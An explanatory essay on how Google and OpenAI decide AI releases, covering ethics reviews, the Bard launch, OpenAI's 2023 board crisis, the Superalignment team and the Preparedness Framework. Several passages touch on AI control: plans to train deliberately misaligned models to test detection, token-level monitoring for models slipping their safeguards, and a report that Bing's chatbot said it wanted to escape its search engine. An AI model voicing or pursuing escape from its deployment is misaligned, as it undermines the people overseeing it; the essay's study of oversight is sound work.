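Google had a procedure that could stop an AI product before release, and it grew out of an employee protest. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Thousands of staff signed a petition against the work, and Google decided not to continue it, according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. That June the company published its AI Principles.

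The principles set seven aims, including avoiding unfair bias and testing systems for safety, and listed four kinds of AI that Google would not build. Three were weapons, surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The fourth was technology likely to cause overall harm, except where Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. No law required the principles, so Google could interpret and later rewrite them on its own.

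In March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council, then ended it about a week later after employees objected to one of the members. The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the council "can't function as we wanted". The council would only have given advice, but without it everyone who decided a case worked for Google.

### How a review worked

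According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. A central Responsible Innovation team ran the process and searched for risky projects whose teams had not requested a review. The team started with about half a dozen full-time employees and drew on ethicists, social scientists and lawyers from across the company.

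Reviewers first identified which principles a project touched and looked up how Google had decided similar cases. They consulted specialists where necessary, then proposed changes to the product team, such as a filter or a limit on who could buy the product. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a more formal method, in which reviewers estimated risk by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency. They also considered the harm of not launching, such as doctors never getting a tool that would help them diagnose disease.

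A review ended in approval, approval with conditions, or non-approval, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. The review team decided ordinary cases itself. Hard cases that affected several products went to a council of senior executives, later named the Advanced Technology Review Council, which could order major changes or stop the project. Its members came from Google's product, research and business divisions, so people responsible for commercial results made the final decision on those cases.

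Google Cloud ran its own reviews. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes a committee of four senior executives who had to agree unanimously on each custom AI project for a customer. Any one of them could therefore hold up a sale, although the committee could escalate a disagreement.

Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside Cloud and research papers (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal, 2023). Research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children needed an ethics review, and every project needed a privacy review. A product team with a doubtful feature and a deadline had little reason to volunteer for an ethics review as well. In 2021, however, the executive council decided that Google should not launch any large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, without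 a full AI Principles review.

### How often reviewers refused

In December 2018, Google reported more than 100 reviews in six months. Most projects fitted the principles, some needed changes, and in "a small number" of cases the company had held off on proceeding. It later reported hundreds of reviews a year. In 2022, reviewers approved most projects, provided that teams applied their suggestions. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reported more than 500 reviews, more than double the previous year's number.

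These figures are hard to reconcile. If about 500 reviews was more than double the 2022 total, the team did at most about 250 that year. Yet Google wrote in 2022 that reviewers were drawing on "thousands" of reviews since 2019. Perhaps only one of the figures included reviews by Cloud and other departments.

Google has not published how many projects it refused or how many changed after review. The closest figure it published is that reviews leading a team to document a model or dataset rose 68% in 2022. Documentation is a mild condition, since outsiders can learn a model's limits from it but it need not delay the launch.

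### Products that Google declined or held back

In 2018 Google Cloud's reviewers proposed not selling a general-purpose facial recognition service until the company had worked through the technical and policy questions, and the executive council agreed. Google later offered a much narrower tool that recognises celebrities in professionally produced video. It sold the tool only to vetted customers, let celebrities opt out, and hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights.

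Google took longer to settle its policy on lending. In 2019 a Cloud committee considered a product for judging creditworthiness and concluded that, with the technology and data of the time, it could treat people unequally by gender or race. The committee reaffirmed this in mid-2020. The committee on customer deals turned down many similar custom projects, and Cloud then paused them all. Reuters reported that in September 2020 Cloud declined, after weeks of discussion, to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to (carried by Euronews as *Voice mimicry and mind control*, 2021). With a settled policy, reviewers no longer have to win the same argument with each new customer's sales team.

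The same Reuters story, *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (Claims Journal, 2021), reports that Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions since early 2020, fearing cultural insensitivity. Microsoft had restricted software that mimics voices, and IBM had rejected a client's request for advanced facial recognition. Panels of executives or other leaders made these decisions at all three companies.

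Google often published research papers but withheld the code or models. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) explains that it allowed a paper on generating speech in a particular person's voice because the method needed better recordings than an impostor could usually find online. It did not release the code. In 2021, Google said that reviewers had withheld models that generate photorealistic faces, which could help people make deepfakes.

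During its review of Imagen, a model that generates images from text, Google at first stopped even its own employees from generating pictures of people. Employees complained, partly because other companies' models allowed it. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing filter could detect realistic ones, so Google began to allow people in images as long as no face looked real. Tests still showed a bias towards lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes, and in 2022 Google decided not to release Imagen to the public. The following year, after weighing the risk of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses and creators, it agreed to offer image generation, including realistic people, with filters and testing.

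Google's reviewers helped to stop products that others at the company wanted to sell or release, which Facebook's integrity teams did not manage in the ranking disputes described earlier. But Google lost relatively little by refusing these products. It gave up some Cloud sales and some credit among researchers, while its main business, search advertising, was never at risk.

### The Bard evaluation

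That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because people might ask a chatbot questions they used to type into Google. In December Google's leaders declared a "code red". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the *New York Times*, reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms. The plan also included ways for AI teams to do their own reviews and a promise to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept.

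Jen Gennai, the founder and leader of the Responsible Innovation team, called a meeting that month. Google scored products for readiness in several categories, and she said engineers would still have to reach 100% on some, such as child safety. For fairness, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough to launch. Google was lowering this threshold in a hurry because a competitor had launched, though a lower threshold can be sensible if everybody knows about it in advance.

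Before Google released its chatbot, Bard, one employee who tested it reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an experiment.

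Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They decided to go ahead with a "limited experimental launch", with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles.

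A year later, an anonymous former employee made a more serious allegation to Fox, that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses. Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, which Mammoth Times reposted, also gives Gennai's defence that Bard was a preview product and that the review steps did not normally apply to demonstrations. The former employee rejected this defence outright.

Bloomberg's account is better supported because it drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. It does not include the claim about editing. Both sides agree that Gennai changed the document in some way, if only by adding risks. It is still unclear whether the senior leaders read the reviewers' conclusion that Bard was not ready. If they did, the escalation worked as Google had designed it, and they knowingly accepted the risk, as NASA's administrator did with Discovery in 2006. If they did not,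 the case is closer to Challenger, where the officials who approved the launch had not heard the engineers' objection.

Gennai's point about demonstrations is hard to reconcile with the 2021 rule that no large language model should launch without a full review, unless a public preview did not count as a launch. Even read strictly, the rule required only a review, with no particular result. The reviewers won some conditions, such as limits on Bard's use of personal pronouns so that users would be less likely to treat it as a person. But on either account they had no power to delay the launch, and the final decision belonged to executives who were trying to catch up with OpenAI.

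Fear for their jobs may also have affected what reviewers were willing to write. In late 2020 and early 2021, after a dispute over research, Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led a separate research team on ethical AI. One former employee said managers discouraged them from working on fairness, to the point that it affected their performance review. Bloomberg's sources said that by early 2023, staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools.

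### The Responsible Innovation team splits

In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its compliance office, describing this as a way to apply the principles more consistently across its products. Some members feared that they would end up protecting Google more than its users. Dave's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024), a Wired report, states that in January 2024 Gennai left her role as director and Sara Tangdall, the lead ethics specialist, left for the software company Salesforce. Google moved 90% of the roughly 30-person team to its trust and safety organisation, and the rest stayed in the compliance office. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but some staff said that managers had not told them how reviews would work in future.

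Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said the move put the team "to the center of our well-established trust and safety efforts", which were already part of product reviews. In April 2024 Google also moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its AI lab. Google's *Building for our AI future* explained that this would put the teams closer to where the company builds and scales its models. Google DeepMind had its own council for reviewing the most advanced models, including Gemini, Bard's successor.

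### Central reviewers or embedded ones

Critics could reasonably see this as the loss of an independent reviewer. The team covered all of Google's core services, so it could apply a decision about synthetic voices in one product to others, and employees knew where to take a concern. A reviewer who works beside a product team may come to feel the same deadline pressure. If several departments each review part of a product, a refusal from one may not stop the others.

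There is also a strong case for moving reviewers closer to products. A central team of 30 that handled more than 500 reviews in a year would have averaged about two every working day, leaving little time to study any one product closely, though other departments helped. Review was optional for most teams, so the central team also missed projects that nobody submitted. Trust and safety staff already took part in product launches and could see a feature early, when it was still easy to change. The DORA researchers made a similar case for reviewing software changes during development.

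However, a team can move closer to a product without losing its independence from the product's managers. The compliance office and the trust and safety organisation both belonged to Google's global affairs division, so the staff who moved in January did not necessarily start working for product managers. But the researchers who moved in April joined the organisation that builds the models. The old team's independence was already limited, because senior executives could decide the hardest cases, and they decided Bard's.

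Embedded reviewers would be as useful as central ones only if they saw every launch, kept a manager outside the product team, and could escalate a refusal. Google seems to have made progress on the first, because by 2023 it said that it reviewed all generative AI projects. It has published much less about the other two.

### The principles since 2025

In February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a shorter version under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress (Google, 2025). It removed the list of AI that it would not build, which had included weapons. The company's AI leaders argued that democracies should lead AI development amid growing international competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on technology that supports national security. The new version still refers to international law and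 human rights.

A flat prohibition is easier for reviewers to apply than a balance of costs and benefits. Under the old list, an employee who objected to a weapons project could point to a published promise, but the new principles require the employee to persuade colleagues that the risks are too high, which is harder if the customer is a government and the contract is large.

The old rule on surveillance was less clear-cut, since someone had to decide what "internationally accepted norms" were. In 2022 the Responsible Innovation team worked with Business for Social Responsibility and concluded that surveillance technology must at least be lawful, legitimate, necessary and proportionate. Reviewers were to ask who the customer was, what the customer would use the technology for, and which safeguards would reduce the harm. They could still ask those questions after 2025, but Google no longer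 had a published ban on surveillance that violated international norms.

In 2026 Google describes its approach as an "AI Responsibility Lifecycle", a four-phase process that runs from early research to monitoring after launch. Its latest progress report lists several layers of oversight, automated tests in which software tries to provoke harmful answers, and expert reviews, according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*. Google DeepMind's models also fall under a separate safety framework. The testing is probably far more thorough than what the original team could do by hand. But an employee who thought a product unready would still need to know which layer could hold back its launch and who could overrule that layer.

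## OpenAI's board and safety teams, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it created a business in 2019 to attract investors, it left the nonprofit's board in control. The board could dismiss the chief executive, as any company's board can. Shareholders normally choose a company's directors, who work for the shareholders' benefit, but OpenAI's investors could not replace its directors, whose duty was to a mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a person at most work, benefits all of humanity.

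At the start of November 2023 the board had six members. Three ran the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat.

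Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, later sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in 2026. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits called by Musk's lawyers, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a board, and that a board may properly fire one who is not advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. On paper, OpenAI's directors therefore had much more power than Facebook's, who could not easily remove Mark Zuckerberg. But they did not sign off on individual launches. If they thought a model unsafe, they could tell Altman not to release it and fire him if he did, provided they heard about the launch in time.

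### The safety board shared with Microsoft

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, reviewed individual models, including GPT-4. Microsoft described it to the British government before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies set up its procedures in 2021, before any law required such a review. They agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff then documented in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including by attacking the model themselves and sometimes by asking outsiders to test it. Microsoft later ran its own review of each product that used a model, because filters and other safeguards at that stage change what users can get out of it.

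This was a form of sign-off, since a model above the threshold was supposed to get the board's approval before release. Microsoft's description covers what the board examined, but not what happened if it refused or whether an executive could overrule it. Someone also had to decide whether a model needed review.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, Windows Central reported. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That statement does not identify the model Microsoft was using two years later. In June 2024 Microsoft first denied to the New York Times that it had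 tried GPT-4 there without approval, but within days it confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version.

The companies had good reasons to try the model on a few users first. Microsoft lists gradual release among its safeguards, and OpenAI did not rush GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and tested it for months before releasing it in March 2023. But a public trial is itself a release to the users in it, and the board existed to judge whether the model was ready for that.

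The trial also produced evidence that the board could have used if it had known about the test. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape its search engine. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have had disturbing exchanges with the chatbot months earlier.

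### What the directors heard about approvals

OpenAI's directors depended mainly on Altman for information about safety reviews. In the winter of 2022 he told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. ChatGPT ran on a type of model that OpenAI had already offered to developers, and the company expected little from it, so the failure to tell the board was less serious than it sounds.

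A third disagreement concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Futurism, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified in the Musk case that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared the model to skip the safety board. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked Schizer to assume that this was true, and Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct.

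Some caution about this evidence is reasonable because Murati now runs a competing AI company, the witnesses were describing events more than two years old, and OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to damage a rival to his own AI company, xAI. But Murati spoke under oath, and her account resembles Toner's, although the two accounts concern different models. In both, someone relied on Altman's word that a safety process had reached a certain result and then found that it had not.

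According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the company's unusual structure to work. Directors who meet occasionally cannot inspect a model themselves. If the person they supervise also controls what they learn about approvals, they may not know they need to intervene, even when they have a clear right to. OpenAI's directors had nobody comparable to the outside assessor who checks Meta's privacy programme.

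### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Altman's closest colleagues had also grown to doubt him. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Fortune (2025), citing the journalist Karen Hao, reported that Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading OpenAI to AGI, and that Sutskever said he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button".

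On 17 November 2023 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. Brockman resigned as president the same day. Investors pressed the directors to reverse the decision, and Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America.

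More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft. Many had money at stake because OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. But some people who worried about safety also wanted Altman back. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, later testified that his return had seemed to her the best way to keep the company from falling apart. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

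Altman returned as chief executive four days after the board removed him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as new directors.

In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. They also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but hastily, without warning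 key stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the accounts of safety approvals. The directors who commissioned the review also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Still, the finding fits what the old directors said at the time. They complained that they could not believe what Altman told them. They did not accuse him of releasing a dangerous model or ask him to withdraw one. But they said he had misreported some safety approvals, among other things, so the dispute was relevant to safety even if nobody disagreed about whether a particular model was safe.

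### How much power the board had

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and even the lawyers their successors hired agreed. But they needed other people's cooperation to keep him out. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, the directors would have controlled a nonprofit with almost nobody left to do the work. They gave in without being formally overruled, and most of those who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats.

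Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, takes the episode as a sign that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they look. That is a fair reading of a board's power to dismiss a chief executive, but the events of November 2023 were a poor test of whether a board could refuse a launch, because the directors never tried. Staff who would quit over a popular chief executive's dismissal might well accept a three-month delay to one model. Refusing a launch would harm a company much less than losing its leader, and the staff's shares would be worth roughly as much the next day.

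The directors' handling of the dismissal also makes it hard to generalise from this case. Employees had to choose between a leader most of them liked and a brief accusation with no examples. The board might have prevailed if it had gathered its evidence, prepared a permanent successor and explained itself to Microsoft in advance. But warning likely opponents would have given them time to organise, and the board had so little staff of its own that it would have struggled to investigate the chief executive without his finding out.

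### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI created a research team called Superalignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), explained that the usual training methods depend on people judging a model's answers, and that people will not be able to judge the work of systems much smarter than themselves. The team aimed to solve this problem within four years.

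The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run many copies of it on alignment. This required a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to check, partly by having other AI systems help check them. The team would then search the model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. To test these methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether it could detect them.

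In December 2023 the team published its best-known experiment, which used a weak model to stand in for human supervisors and a strong one for a future superhuman system. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor, and with an adjusted training method it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was still below its full ability.

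OpenAI announced this work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. The team did not review releases, and OpenAI did not need its approval to launch anything.

### The promise of computing power

OpenAI also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning processing power, to the problem over the next four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that the team's quarterly budgets never came close to this, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. Senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

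The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year. The team should have received 20 units in its first year if the company owed 20% every year, 5 units if it owed 5% a year for four years, and perhaps only 1 or 2 if it could leave most of the total until the fourth year. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute to the problem, so it could have argued that the computing power those teams used counted too. Because the promise covered only what the company had secured "to date", the promised amount would have become a smaller part of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

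None of these readings explains why managers kept refusing the extra requests. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, stopped taking part in the team's work. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. Both may be true, since losing its strongest advocate would make the team's existing shortage worse.

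### "Shiny products"

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. He wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike announced his own resignation that week and was much more critical. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other research groups.

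Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They favoured close testing of models under development over theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. They also wrote that delaying a release to meet the company's safety standard was acceptable.

Altman and Brockman's reply offered a real alternative to Leike's priorities. Researchers can measure how a current model fails, but nobody can yet test a method on a superhuman system, and money spent on the wrong theory is wasted. But Leike's team also ran experiments, using GPT-4 in its December paper, so the choice was not as sharp as they suggested. Lawfare published a harsher interpretation, that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, but the evidence shows only that the company preferred to use its chips for other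 things and did not keep a public promise in any obvious sense. Later in May the board formed a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) describes as overseeing major model releases.

Closing the team removed researchers, a claim on computing power and two senior people who could argue for safety inside the company. The team had never had the authority to stop a launch. The closest it came was Sutskever's vote on the board, which he had lost in November. Google's Responsible Innovation team, by contrast, could set conditions on ordinary products.

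Former employees also had a financial reason to stay silent. OpenAI's exit agreements barred them from criticising the company, or even mentioning the ban, and allowed OpenAI to take back shares they had already earned. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity partly because they feared losing theirs. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Until then, the people best placed to report that managers had overruled a safety team might have lost their shares for doing so.

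### The AGI Readiness team

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, a small group that advised on how well the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, announced the closure as he left. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he said that whether the labs and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He left mainly because he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and the other members to other groups.

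The team could only advise, so spreading its members around the company might have put some of them closer to decisions. But no single group was now responsible for advising on whether the company was ready for what it was building, and every product team may find such advice unwelcome. A separate Preparedness team tested new models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI kept that team, which became the subject of another dispute in 2026.

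Campbell left OpenAI within weeks of the closure. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she testified about the loss of her team, but she also said that Musk's company xAI probably had a worse approach to safety.

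## Who decides on a release at OpenAI

On 18 December 2023, about four weeks after Sam Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and leaves more ordinary harms to other policies.

In that version, OpenAI (2023) planned to score each model on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, which covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself or do AI research without human help. The possible scores were low, medium, high and critical, and staff would score each model with and without its safeguards. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below for OpenAI to release it, and high or below for OpenAI to keep developing it. A new Safety Advisory Group (SAG), with staff from across the company,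 gave advice. OpenAI's leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

These limits left little to dispute once a model had its scores, but the second score relied on a weak method. Staff repeated the same tests with the model's safeguards switched on, an approach OpenAI later called flawed. Repeating a test can show that a model now refuses a dangerous question, but it shows much less about safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring that catches malicious users or a rule that only vetted laboratories get access.

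### From test results to a decision

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took effect in April 2025 and tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It applies to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical." A model at "High" would make an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at "Critical" would create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well.

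The rules cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major changes to existing models, and powerful agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), including those that only employees will use. The SAG decides whether the rules apply in doubtful cases. Staff run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG then concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed one, or needs more study, for example by outside experts or in a laboratory.

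If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that would remain. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It is meant to keep its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

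The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person he designates, who can "approve or reject" it. According to an appendix on decision-making, the leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision for the group. The leadership can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster".

The last rule is sensible in one respect, because without it a committee could block a model by never finishing its review, and would not have to justify a refusal. But a time limit would have solved that problem without letting the leadership skip the review. As written, one executive can choose the advisers, reject their advice or act before they give it. The SAG therefore has the weakest degree of authority, which is to advise, although its advice is better documented than that of most advisers. OpenAI promises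 to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of its recommendation, with limits for sensitive information, so an executive who rejected the advice would have to expect colleagues to find out.

### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rules in 2026, to a model called Astra. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. The rules required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, because it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

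In August OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the threshold and paused work on it. It also introduced monitoring that checks every token, or fragment of text, a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had convinced it that Astra met the threshold. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, officials told reporters that they had trained the model to resist harmful requests, would monitor it for signs that it had got past its safeguards, and would offer it first to a limited group. Amelia Glaese, the vice president in charge of safety work, said the measures might "sometimes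 slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". The rollout began that week. The framework required the SAG to judge the model's abilities and the safeguards, and the chief executive or his delegate to accept any remaining risk.

OpenAI's rule required it to specify Critical safeguards but not to put them in the framework, so a blog post and a set of internal controls could arguably satisfy it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, objects that OpenAI improvised the measures when it needed them. The campaign has the better argument about the rule's purpose. A standard that a company writes in advance limits what it can do with a finished model that customers are waiting for. If the company writes the standard and judges the model in the same few weeks, it can fit the standard to the model, even without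 meaning to.

### If a rival releases first

Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon, without the filters that OpenAI requires. Anyone OpenAI's filters turn away can now use the rival's model, so the filters prevent less harm than before but still hinder legitimate biologists.

OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It can then adjust its own requirements for that kind of danger only if it

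- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledges the change publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back up that claim.

The least careful developer determines the minimum set by the last condition. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95 dangerous requests in 100 and a rival's stopped 20, OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 21 and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk therefore matters most. OpenAI would have to show that a second badly protected model adds little risk beyond the first. That may be false if the second is easier to use or has far more users. OpenAI makes this judgment itself, and it would gain customers by finding that the risk was small.

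The duty to tell the public also has a gap. Whenever the SAG judges a model's safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival is careless, the SAG could therefore become more lenient without OpenAI using the clause or announcing an adjustment.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Since OpenAI's leadership can overrule the SAG, only the board might be able to stop a chief executive determined to release a model. The board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, but at first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, and the heads of five technical and safety teams. Observers noted that a panel made up entirely of insiders might provide little or no independent oversight (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Altman would also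 have been reviewing release decisions that the framework gave to him.

The committee spent 90 days examining OpenAI's safety processes, and OpenAI then adopted its recommendation for independent oversight. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, named Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman was no longer a member. Along with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. It had already reviewed the safety evaluations of o1, a model OpenAI released that month.

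OpenAI's executives brief the committee on the evaluations of major models. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also depended on management for information, and found some of it wrong. The new committee has regular contact with safety staff as well, so it may hear about a problem that an executive plays down.

### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, obtained promises about safety decisions in return for not opposing the change.

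The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as a committee of the nonprofit. Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information its directors get. On safety and security issues, the committee and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This gives committee members legal grounds to refuse a profitable launch that would endanger people outside the company.

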